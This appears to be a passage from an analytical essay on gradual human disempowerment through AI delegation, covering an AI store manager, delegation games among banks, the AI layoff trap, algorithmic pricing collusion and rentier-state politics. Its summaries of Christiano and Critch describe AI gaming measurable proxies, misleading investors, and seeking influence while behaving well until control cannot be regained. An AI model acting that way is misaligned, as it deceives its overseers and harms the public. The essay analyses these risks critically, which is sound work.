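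Luna made some ordinary mistakes, such as buying too many kinds of scented candle and charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also treated staff erratically, letting 27 late arrivals pass without a warning but then dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own written policy. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and has stepped in several times when Luna did not follow labour law, so Luna has less authority than the word "manager" suggests.

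Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The shop is also a weak experiment, because nobody ran a similar one with a human manager, and many new shops lose money in their first months. Andon Labs plans to replace Luna's model as better ones appear, so later results may differ. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson welcomes Luna's kindness to staff but says that more ruthless models made more money in other tests. An owner who chose a model only for its profits might therefore get a harsher manager.

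### When owners keep their claims but lose control

Investors still legally own a fund when software manages it. A saver with $10,000 in a $100 million fund owns one ten-thousandth of it, whether a person or a program picks the investments, and her stake rises or falls in value with the fund. She doesn't need to understand the program any more than she needs to understand how a human manager thinks. She has some control because she can withdraw her money or join other investors in replacing the manager.

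These powers are only useful if she can tell when to use them, and a fund's returns are a surprisingly poor guide. Suppose a fund beats the market by *a* percentage points a year on average, and its lead in a single year typically varies by *s* points around that average. To be reasonably sure that the lead isn't luck, she needs about

(2*s*/*a*)² years of results.

If *a* is 2 and *s* is 10, the result is 100 years. Even a lead of 4 points would take 25 years to confirm. If a program reduced her returns by 2 points a year, perhaps because its supplier gained from some of its trades, she would need about 100 years to detect the loss from returns alone. Audits, published holdings and fee comparisons can reveal problems sooner, but only if someone other than the supplier understands enough to check them.

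Owners can also lose control because they can't act in time, as at Knight Capital, or because they have no workable alternative. If software had run the supermarket chain for five years and the buyers who knew its suppliers had left, the directors could still vote to switch the software off, but the shelves would be half empty within a week. The shareholders would still own the chain and receive its profits, but the software vendor could raise its fee or change the system's priorities with little fear of being replaced.

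The Kazakh government is still in a strong position as Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder, because it elects the board and appoints the chief executive. On 1 December 2026 it appointed a new chief executive, and the president criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors" (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The government could remove SKAI just as easily, because people still do the board's work. That would become harder if the fund's companies came to rely on AI for most of their decisions and kept too few people who could take over.

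### If everyone used the same model

Suppose a good model estimates that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. The first fund to use the model can buy at $100 and expect to gain $10. If every investor uses it, no one will sell for less than $110, so the price rises at once and nobody gains an advantage. Something like this happens when researchers publish ways of predicting share prices. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 such predictors and found that returns from trading on them were 58 per cent lower after publication. Part of the fall probably occurred because the original patterns were partly luck, but they attributed much of it to investors who had read the research.

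The argument applies less well to running a business. If every supermarket used the same model to waste less food, none would have an edge over its rivals, but food could still become cheaper. Even in trading, a shared model gives investors a reason to look for what it has missed. If the share is really worth $95, an investor who realises this can profit by betting against everyone else. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices can't reflect all costly information, because nobody would then have a reason to pay for it. Investors are therefore unlikely to all use one model for long, although a lone sceptic may run out of money before the price falls.

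Shared errors are the more serious problem. Suppose each of *n* investors misjudges the share's value by a typical amount *s*, and the correlation between any two investors' errors is *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error in their average estimate is

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 100 investors are each typically wrong by $10 and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by only $1. If the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.5, the average is wrong by about $7, and adding more investors hardly helps. A shared model can still be worth using if it is accurate enough. If it reduced each investor's typical error to 50 cents, the average would be wrong by only 50 cents even with *ρ* at 1, which is better than the $1 error without the model. The danger is greatest in unusual conditions, when a model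 that has been reliable for years may fail for all its users at once.

Investors can make similar mistakes even when they use different software. In August 2007, many American funds that traded with statistical models lost heavily within days, while the market as a whole moved little. Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* suggests that one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, which hurt other funds with similar positions and forced them to sell too. Language models may have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

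Models that make similar errors on a test may still make different decisions, as the very different results of the six cryptocurrency traders suggest. JPMorgan's change could even make investors' votes more varied, because many investors used to rely on the same two proxy advisers. *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers, describes a coming "fragmentation era" for investor votes. But if other asset managers build their platforms on the same few language models, much of the old uniformity may return, and companies will find its source harder to trace.

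## Whether a market would choose AI control even if it did harm

### What it means for a market to choose

JPMorgan's managers decided to replace their proxy advisers with software, but nobody decides how much of an economy AI should run. A market "chooses" a technology when firms using it earn more, grow faster and take customers from the rest. Suppose two supermarket chains start at the same size. One hands its buying decisions to AI and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps its human buyers and grows by 5 per cent. After twenty years the first chain has 72 per cent of their combined sales, although nobody compared the two methods and picked one. The change happens faster if the slower chain copies its rival or investors move their money to the faster one.

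Customers take part in this choice whenever they shop, but they judge the bread and its price, not how the chain makes decisions. Their influence is also proportional to their money, so if AI moved income from employees to the owners of firms, businesses would produce more of what owners want, even if nobody's wishes had changed.

### When competitive markets are efficient

The main theoretical reason to trust the outcome of competition is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. It gives conditions under which a competitive market is efficient, meaning no rearrangement of goods and work could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

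The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rearrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann couldn't have afforded her new goods at market prices, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, since otherwise they could have bought something they liked better for the same money. The new goods therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But firms seeking the highest profit already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so they couldn't supply the new goods.

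Each step relies on assumptions about the market, and AI could undermine several of them.

| Condition | How it could fail when AI systems decide |
|---|---|
| There are no externalities | A bank's faulty lending system can bankrupt a builder, whose suppliers then go unpaid |
| People know what they are trading | A customer can't tell how an insurer's system set her premium, and the insurer's board may not know either |
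| A market exists for everything people care about | Nobody sells insurance against voters losing influence over the economy |
| No buyer or seller can influence prices | A few companies may supply most of the AI, and pricing programs may learn to keep prices high |

Markets run by people don't meet these conditions either. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that markets with imperfect information or missing kinds of insurance are generally inefficient. To show that competition would lead to harmful AI control, one has to show that the harm would be large and that the firms causing it would escape most of it, not just that a condition fails.

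Efficiency is also a low standard. If one person owned every farm and factory and everyone else had nothing, the outcome could still be efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owner with less. An economy in which the owners of AI received nearly all the income could also be efficient.

### An illustration with ten banks

Suppose ten banks can each let an AI system decide who gets a loan. In this invented example, delegating the decision earns a bank $3 million a year. All the systems share hidden flaws, so each bank that delegates makes a financial crisis more likely. The added risk from each such bank costs the ten banks a combined average of $10 million a year, shared equally.

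A bank that delegates gains $3 million and bears $1 million of the harm it causes, so it is $2 million better off. Every other bank has the same incentive. If all ten delegate, each gains $3 million but bears $1 million of harm from each of the ten banks, which leaves it $7 million worse off than if none had delegated. If one bank alone then went back to human loan officers, it would be $9 million worse off than if none had delegated.

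In general, let *g* be a firm's gain from delegating, *h* the total harm it causes and *N* the number of firms that share the harm equally. If *m* other firms already delegate, one more firm gets

−*mh*/*N* if it refuses, and

*g* − (*m* + 1)*h*/*N* if it delegates.

The difference is *g* − *h*/*N*. The number of other firms that delegate has dropped out, so a firm that cares only about profit delegates whenever

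*g* > *h*/*N*,

whatever it expects its rivals to do. If all of them delegate, each ends up with *g* − *h*, so the group loses if *h* > *g*. Competition therefore leads firms into a result that they would all rather avoid when *g* lies between *h*/*N* and *h*.

Three banks with the same figures would not delegate, because each would bear a third of the $10 million harm, about $3.3 million, which is more than its gain. But this holds only because the harm falls on the banks themselves. If four-fifths of it fell on borrowers and taxpayers instead, a bank's share of the harm from its own decision would drop to about $0.7 million, and all three would delegate. Each bank would then end up $1 million better off, while the public would lose $24 million. A single bank with no competitors would delegate too, since it would bear only $2 million of the harm.

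The ten banks would gain from a rule that stopped all of them, so they might well ask for one. The three banks that pass most of the harm to the public would lose from such a rule and have reason to oppose it.

The example leaves out benefits to customers. If each bank's AI system also saved borrowers $8 million through cheaper and faster loans, delegation would be good for society as a whole, though the ten banks would still lose. The example also treats the decision as final. Banks that deal with one another for years could agree not to delegate and could punish any bank that broke the agreement. This is hard when no bank can see how the others make decisions, and competition law may forbid some such agreements.

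### Three stories about automated economies

Several writers have imagined an economy in which steps like this accumulate. An early version, *Ascended Economy?* (2016) by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer is a mother driving her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, raising profits each time. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy grows without serving anyone.

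Alexander himself raises the main objection, which is that every chain of suppliers should end with a human customer, because the first companies exist to sell things to people and later companies exist to supply the first. Every chain of shareholders should also end with a human owner. He can think of only a few ways around this. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to get steel might, by accident, keep trading with each other for ever. Small errors might also build up. If each company in a chain of a hundred carried out 99 per cent of what its customer wanted, the last would carry out only about 37 per cent of what the first customer wanted. Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought AI would become superintelligent in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

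In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains how such errors might arise even when people are watching. AI learns by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual ones, and a company can measure profit more easily than its value to customers. As AI gets better at pursuing these measures, it finds ways to improve them without achieving the real goals. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors grow richer on paper while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People correct the worst cases for a while, but eventually the corrections also depend on AI that pursues simple measures.

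The ten banks know about the harm and still can't avoid it, whereas Christiano's investors may never be sure that anything is wrong. His essay also describes a more sudden danger, that some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well until a crisis makes it impossible for people to regain control. This could happen without much competition, though competition would probably give such systems more work and more access.

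The most detailed of the three stories is the "production web" in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies start selling an AI assistant for managers. Managers find that it can do most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than people can. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time it is clear that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

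Critch tells three versions of the story. In the second, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, the banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business until stricter countries relax theirs. All three versions end the same way. Critch concludes that replacing one company or fixing one AI system wouldn't change the result, because another company would take the same step under the same competitive pressure.

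One weakness in this story is that a company can compete hard and still serve its owners. If its AI does what shareholders want, the company can produce as cheaply as any rival and pay them the proceeds. Shareholders also want to stay alive, so they would not want the AI to do anything that would kill them. A possible answer is that directors may gradually give up their ways of telling the AI what they want. If a weekly board meeting delays deals, a board that fears losing business makes it monthly and later cancels it, even though it would rather keep the meeting and have its rivals slow down too.

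How far this would go depends on how much supervision slows a company's growth. Suppose it reduces growth from 10 per cent a year to 9. If a supervised company and an unsupervised rival started at the same size, the supervised one would still have 39 per cent of their combined sales after fifty years. That would be a serious loss, but there would be time to respond. If supervision halved the growth rate, the supervised company's share would fall to 9 per cent. Nobody has measured this effect in highly automated companies, so the three stories show how people could lose control, but not how likely that is. They are mostly about the economic side of gradual disempowerment.

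### The AI Layoff Trap

A more exact argument comes from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, who model an industry in which dismissed workers are also lost customers. There are *N* identical firms, and each chooses what share of its jobs to automate. A worker costs *w* and AI does the same job for *c*, so automating a job saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*. Dismissed workers recover a share *η* of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by

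*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firms divide these sales equally, so the firm that automates the job loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It starts to automate if *s* > *ℓ*/*N*, which is the ten banks' rule with *s* in place of *g* and *ℓ* in place of *h*. It then continues until it has automated a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs. The share that would maximize the firms' total profit is smaller, at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

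Suppose there are seven firms, a worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $30, so each automated job saves $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and dismissed workers recover 30 per cent of their pay. Each automated job then costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the firm responsible bears $5. With *k* at $100, each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, but together they would earn most at 35 per cent. (These proportions match one of the paper's own illustrations.)

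| Share of jobs automated | Change in daily profit per original job | Workers' daily income per original job |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100.00 |
| 35 per cent (highest joint profit) | +$6.13 | $75.50 |
| 65 per cent (result of competition) | +$1.63 | $54.50 |

Competition wastes almost three-quarters of the profit the firms could have made, and workers lose as well. With very many firms, the share of automated jobs would rise to 70 per cent and the extra profit would disappear. A single firm would avoid this waste because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. More competition therefore makes the problem worse in this model, contrary to the usual view that it protects the public.

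Better AI doesn't help, because if AI also produces more than a worker does, each firm automates further to try to take sales from the others, and these gains cancel out once they all do it. New firms entering the industry don't remove the gap either. Spending by owners or falling wages can narrow it, but among the remedies the paper compares, only a tax on each automated job closes it. The result depends on dismissed workers ending up poorer. If they found better-paid work, *ℓ* would be negative and firms would automate too little.

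In the worst case, every job is equally easy to automate and *ℓ* is larger than *s*. Each firm then automates everything and earns less than if no firm had automated anything. With the costs above, this happens only if dismissed workers cut their spending on the industry's products by more than $70 for each $100 of lost pay. That is implausible for a single industry, since hotel receptionists, for example, don't spend most of their wages on hotel rooms. It is more plausible for an entire economy, but in that case much of the owners' spending also comes back to the firms.

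The basic model also measures losses in money rather than goods. Firms produce as much after automation as before, so when spending falls, prices fall too. Buyers from outside the industry then pay less for the same goods, but the model doesn't count this as a benefit. Economists usually treat harm that works through prices differently from harm such as pollution, because a price change that hurts one person often helps another. When they extend the model to more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that figures in money understate what people can buy. Their model gives good reason to think that firms could reduce their own profits by automating too fast, but weaker reason to think that society as a whole would become poorer.

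Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open with the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. One company's explanation for its own layoffs is weak evidence, and the two researchers say they have identified a structural weakness in the economy, not a crisis already happening.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

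Researchers have direct evidence of one way in which delegated decisions can harm customers without anyone intending it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how valuable it expects each possible price to be, given the prices that it and its rivals charged last time. After each round it adjusts the entry for the price it has just charged. Suppose the entry was 100, the round's profit was 8 and the best entry for the next round is 110. A program that gives new evidence a weight of one-tenth, and values the next round at 95 per cent of the present one, changes the entry to

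0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 110) = 101.25.

The program tries prices at random in the beginning and later mostly charges the price with the highest entry.

The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This looks like the way a cartel deters cheating. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at high prices, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 16 in that round but only 4 in each of the next two. Undercutting then earns it 24 over the three rounds instead of 30.

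Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) cast doubt on this explanation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They reproduced the high prices, then tested the trained programs with learning switched off and found that retaliation deterred only price cuts that no profit-seeking firm would choose. Other price cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them. A new competitor might, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites earlier work in which high prices collapsed when programs faced opponents they hadn't trained with.

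More capable programs may be better at this. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning sometimes learned to keep prices high much faster, and that in those cases neither firm could gain by changing its strategy. Prices can also rise without any strategy. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies simple programs that estimate demand from a faulty model and then set the price that seems best. For example, if two shops' programs happen to raise prices in the same week, each shop loses few customers to the other, and its program may underestimate how many customers a higher price would drive away.

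Real markets show some of the same effects. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with only one local competitor. Profit margins rose when both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern makes it less likely that the software simply helped each station run its business better. But most of the research concerns markets with two sellers, and firms generally find it harder to keep prices high as their number grows, so the result may not apply to a market with ten firms.

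Investment programs can learn something similar. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated AI traders with private information about an asset's value. A trader who trades on such information too aggressively moves the price and reveals the information. The simulated traders learned to hold back, which gave them higher profits than competition would allow and made prices less accurate. Dou and colleagues found two causes. In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignore information, the programs learned to use the price as a signal and punish any trader who stopped holding back. In other markets they learned badly, apparently because a few unlucky losses led them to abandon aggressive trading permanently.

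Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent, and the Wharton paper says that the traders had neither. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, though the distinction makes no difference to a driver who pays more for petrol. It does matter in law. Cartel cases usually depend on proof of an agreement, so the usual legal protection may not apply when programs arrive at high prices by themselves.

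In these cases, firms gain from delegating decisions to AI at their customers' expense, so the firms have no reason to want the decisions back. Higher prices also wouldn't protect anyone's job, since a firm that charges more can still save money by automating.

### Why markets may reward control

A firm that can't control its AI system will often lose money, which gives it a reason to be careful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI is usually too unreliable to make business sense. Self-driving cars are their best example. A test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. A car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the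 following year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, became the leading American robotaxi company. California regulators also contributed to this outcome by suspending Cruise's permit after the accident.

Smaller cases fit the same pattern. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, lost money until Anthropic made several improvements, including making it check prices before quoting them. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, but a year later it was hiring people again because service quality had suffered.

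Insurers can also make firms careful. Suppose an AI system would earn a company $3 million a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 million disaster. The average cost is $5 million a year, so a company that had to pay for the disaster wouldn't use the system. But a company worth only $100 million can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is $1 million a year. It would use the system, and victims would bear the rest of the loss. If the company had to insure the full $500 million, the insurer would charge at least $5 million a year, and the company wouldn't use the system. In late 2025, though, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves the risk with the company, which encourages caution only if the company has enough money to lose.

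Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Generative AI reached many American adults much sooner, but a 2024 survey that the two cite found that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote with Stephan Rabanser and others, tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than ability. Companies may therefore keep people in charge of important decisions for longer than test scores suggest.

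Slow adoption gives people more time to notice harm, but it doesn't change the ten banks' calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can reward carelessness. Steamboat companies and meatpackers in the United States once competed by neglecting safety, because passengers, customers and workers suffered most of the harm and couldn't easily judge the danger. Regulation ended many such races by making companies pay for the harm. The two sides disagree less about how markets work than about whether competition will typically reward carelessness with AI.

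"Control" also has a narrower meaning in this argument than in the rest of the debate. It means that a firm's AI does what the firm wants, which is what a market rewards. The German petrol stations presumably controlled their software in this sense, and their customers still paid more. As AI becomes more reliable, firms will have less reason of their own to keep people reviewing its decisions, and the public may lose the protection of human review, which firms kept only because AI made expensive mistakes.

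### Evidence that would separate the two views

A record of who pays when AI fails would be useful evidence. Knight Capital's shareholders bore most of its trading loss, as the optimistic view predicts. If the companies responsible bore most large losses over the next few years, the market would give firms a strong reason to keep control of their decisions, but they would have little reason to do so if the losses fell mainly on customers, dismissed workers or taxpayers.

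Researchers could also compare firms in the same industry that keep different amounts of human review. If Critch's story is right, firms with less review will grow faster, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many of them will have costly failures and reverse course, as Klarna did. A simple comparison could mislead, because well-managed firms may both grow faster and supervise their AI better. If one state required human review by law and its neighbour did not, comparing firms across the two states would be a fairer test.

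Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits. Such a fall would support their theory, but its absence wouldn't refute it, because in the seven-firm example profits are still slightly higher than before automation, even though competition has wasted most of the possible gain. Their model also predicts the largest excess in industries with many competing firms. Early adoption doesn't test this well, because the first buyers of AI have tended to be large companies with money to spend.

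Firms' attitudes to a common limit might reveal more. Suppose a researcher asks banks whether they would keep human loan officers if their rivals didn't, and whether they would support a rule requiring every bank to keep them. Banks caught in the ten-bank trap would answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Banks that pass most of the harm to the public would answer no to both. Banks that find human review profitable would answer yes to the first and have little need for the rule. The researcher would need to check the answers against what the banks do, since a large bank might support a costly rule mainly because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

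## Why rulers and owners need people, and what changes if they do not

Drivers who pay too much for petrol because of pricing software can still vote for a government that promises to act. This gives people some protection from harmful markets, as long as governments have reasons to listen to them. Governments listen partly because of elections, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Companies need people's work and cooperation too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this need, and that elections would then have much less influence over governments.

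### Explicit and implicit control

People have explicit control when they deliberately steer institutions, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They have implicit control when institutions can't run without their work, taxes and cooperation. Bus drivers who strike for better pay are using explicit control. But even if they never strike, the bus company has to pay them enough to keep them, and the city has to remain affordable for them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

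Explicit control often depends on implicit control. If most buses drive themselves, the remaining drivers keep the legal right to strike, but a strike no longer shuts down the service.

The argument has six claims.

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and workers receive about 60 per cent of the income, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people.
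2. People keep these systems working in their interest through explicit and implicit control.
3. If the systems need less human work and judgement, both kinds of control weaken. For example, people who lose their wages also lose influence as customers.
4. The systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. A video company that earns more when viewers can't stop watching could use AI to make its videos more addictive.
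5. When one system stops serving people, it can affect the others, because companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events. In the worst case, they can't keep themselves alive.

All of this could happen if governments and firms just followed their own incentives, including the competitive pressure to delegate, even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed anyone. The third claim matters most, but it applies fully only if AI can do nearly all the work people do. If AI replaced a third of human work, employers and governments would still need people for the rest, and people would keep much of their implicit control.

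### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment could leave people comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as before, or become richer, but their share of influence over the economy shrinks. Suppose people direct all the activity in an economy of size 100. If they later direct 200 while AI systems direct another 9,800, people have twice as much as before but control only 2 per cent of the total.

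In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. For example, if a family spends half its income on rent and heating, and its income doubles while those costs rise fivefold, its entire income will no longer cover them.

Culture could also change in ways that harm people more than any earlier ideology could. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose influence as their communities failed, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. In a milder case, human culture might flourish and still matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states they live in.

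People may disagree about whether relative disempowerment would be bad. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society managed well by benevolent AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that assessing disempowerment requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who wants only comfort might accept the utopia, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would probably object even if it harmed no one.

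### How a loss of influence could spread

Suppose AI replaces most workers in a country, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. If the government cut payments to its critics, they could not retaliate by withholding taxes or work.

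Jan Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, says that many people respond to this problem by assuming another part of society will solve it. When he describes the loss of wages, they expect the state to redistribute money. When he asks why the state would keep doing so, they expect democratic institutions and cultural values to restrain it. When he says that culture may change too, they look to the economy or the government again. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but AI could weaken all three systems at the same time and for the same reason.

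This is a good argument against studying the economy in isolation, but it doesn't show that all three systems will fail. The connections between them can also preserve human influence. For example, citizens with a secure income would have time to campaign and money to support newspapers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down.

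### War, taxes and representation

One theory holds that rulers share power because they need people. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers granted many rights while trying to pay for wars. A king who wanted an army needed money and men. He could take some by force, but merchants hid their wealth and villagers rebelled, so he often got more by bargaining. In 1297, while at war with France, Edward I of England had to promise not to levy certain taxes without the consent of the realm. Mass armies gave ordinary people similar bargaining power. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions of them.

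Being needed did not always bring people rights. Russian tsars raised large armies from peasants who had almost no legal protection, and slave owners in the Americas depended on the people they enslaved. People gain power from being needed only if they can withhold their cooperation and the ruler does better by bargaining than by using force.

Even if people kept their jobs, AI could therefore weaken their position by making it easier to watch and punish them. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post that makes a similar argument, cites an index from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance in 2019. The post also argues that industrial work helped people organise by bringing large numbers of them together in cities. Any technology that disperses workers could make strikes harder to arrange.

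### The winning coalition

Some people's support matters more to a leader than others'. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains how this affects policy. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. This coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

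Suppose a leader has $100 million a year to spend on staying in power. She can divide it among her winning coalition or use it to give the whole country clean water, which is worth $500 a year to each person. With 1,000 people in her coalition, each could have $100,000 in cash, so they prefer the money. With 10 million, each could have only $10, so they prefer the water. In general, if *B* is the budget, *W* the number of people in the coalition and *v* the value of the public service to each of them, the coalition prefers the public service when

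*B*/*W* < *v*.

In this example, that happens once the coalition has more than 200,000 members. The theory explains why even a selfish leader may provide good public services if she needs many supporters.

AI would not shrink a democracy's winning coalition directly, because a voter who loses her job keeps her vote. It could shrink a dictator's coalition if he needed fewer soldiers and officials. But both kinds of leader would prefer to depend on fewer people, because a small coalition is easier to satisfy. A democratic leader therefore also has a motive to weaken elections if nobody can stop her.

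The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone found that many of the book's results disappeared when they corrected how it separated coalition size from other features of democracy. The water example may still describe leaders' incentives correctly, but it is hard to tell from the data how much coalition size matters by itself.

### Concessions under threat of revolt

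Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) is an influential account of why a rich elite would let poor people vote when it could offer them money instead. Poor people can threaten a revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, so an elite that promises them lower taxes can break the promise when the danger passes. The vote is a more believable concession because it is harder to take back. One of the book's main examples is Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which Parliament passed after serious riots. An elite can also choose repression, and is more likely to do so when it would lose little by it.

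A simple example shows how this calculation depends on people's cooperation. Suppose a ruler has revenue *R*, of which a share *d* depends on people working and paying taxes. They demand a concession that would cost him *c*, and will stop cooperating if he refuses. If he cares only about revenue, he concedes when

*dR* > *c*.

Suppose a ruler has revenue of 100 and people demand a concession that would cost him 20. If 60 per cent of his revenue depends on their cooperation, refusing would cost him 60, so he concedes and keeps 80. If only 10 per cent depends on it, refusing would cost him 10, so he refuses and keeps 90. He does better by refusing whenever the share is below 20 per cent.

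The ruler compares the cost of a concession with the amount he would lose by refusing it, so the share of his revenue that people contribute can be misleading on its own. Suppose AI raises his revenue to 600 and people still contribute 60 of it. Their share has fallen to 10 per cent, but he still grants a concession that costs 20 because refusing would lose him 60. If they asked for a fifth of his new revenue, he would refuse, because that would cost him 120. Unless AI replaces their contribution, then, people keep the power to defend what they already have, but they can still lose the power to claim a share of new wealth.

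Repression also changes the result. If the ruler could end the protest at a cost of 10, he would do that instead of conceding, even with 60 per cent of his revenue at stake. He might also refuse if he expected most people to keep working. If only a quarter of the cooperation stopped, he would lose 15, which is less than the concession would cost. The example leaves out elections and any concern the ruler has for his people, either of which could lead him to concede even when refusing would cost him less.

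### Evidence from oil states

Rentier states already depend little on their people's work, because they live mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing that work. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence for what AI might do. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces demands for a say in government. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, oil wealth does less than other economic growth to move people into the education and skilled jobs that help them organise.

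Oil states may also have been less democratic for other reasons. A badly run dictatorship, for example, might rely on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to account for such explanations by comparing each country with its own past over long periods, in some cases back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. In some of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

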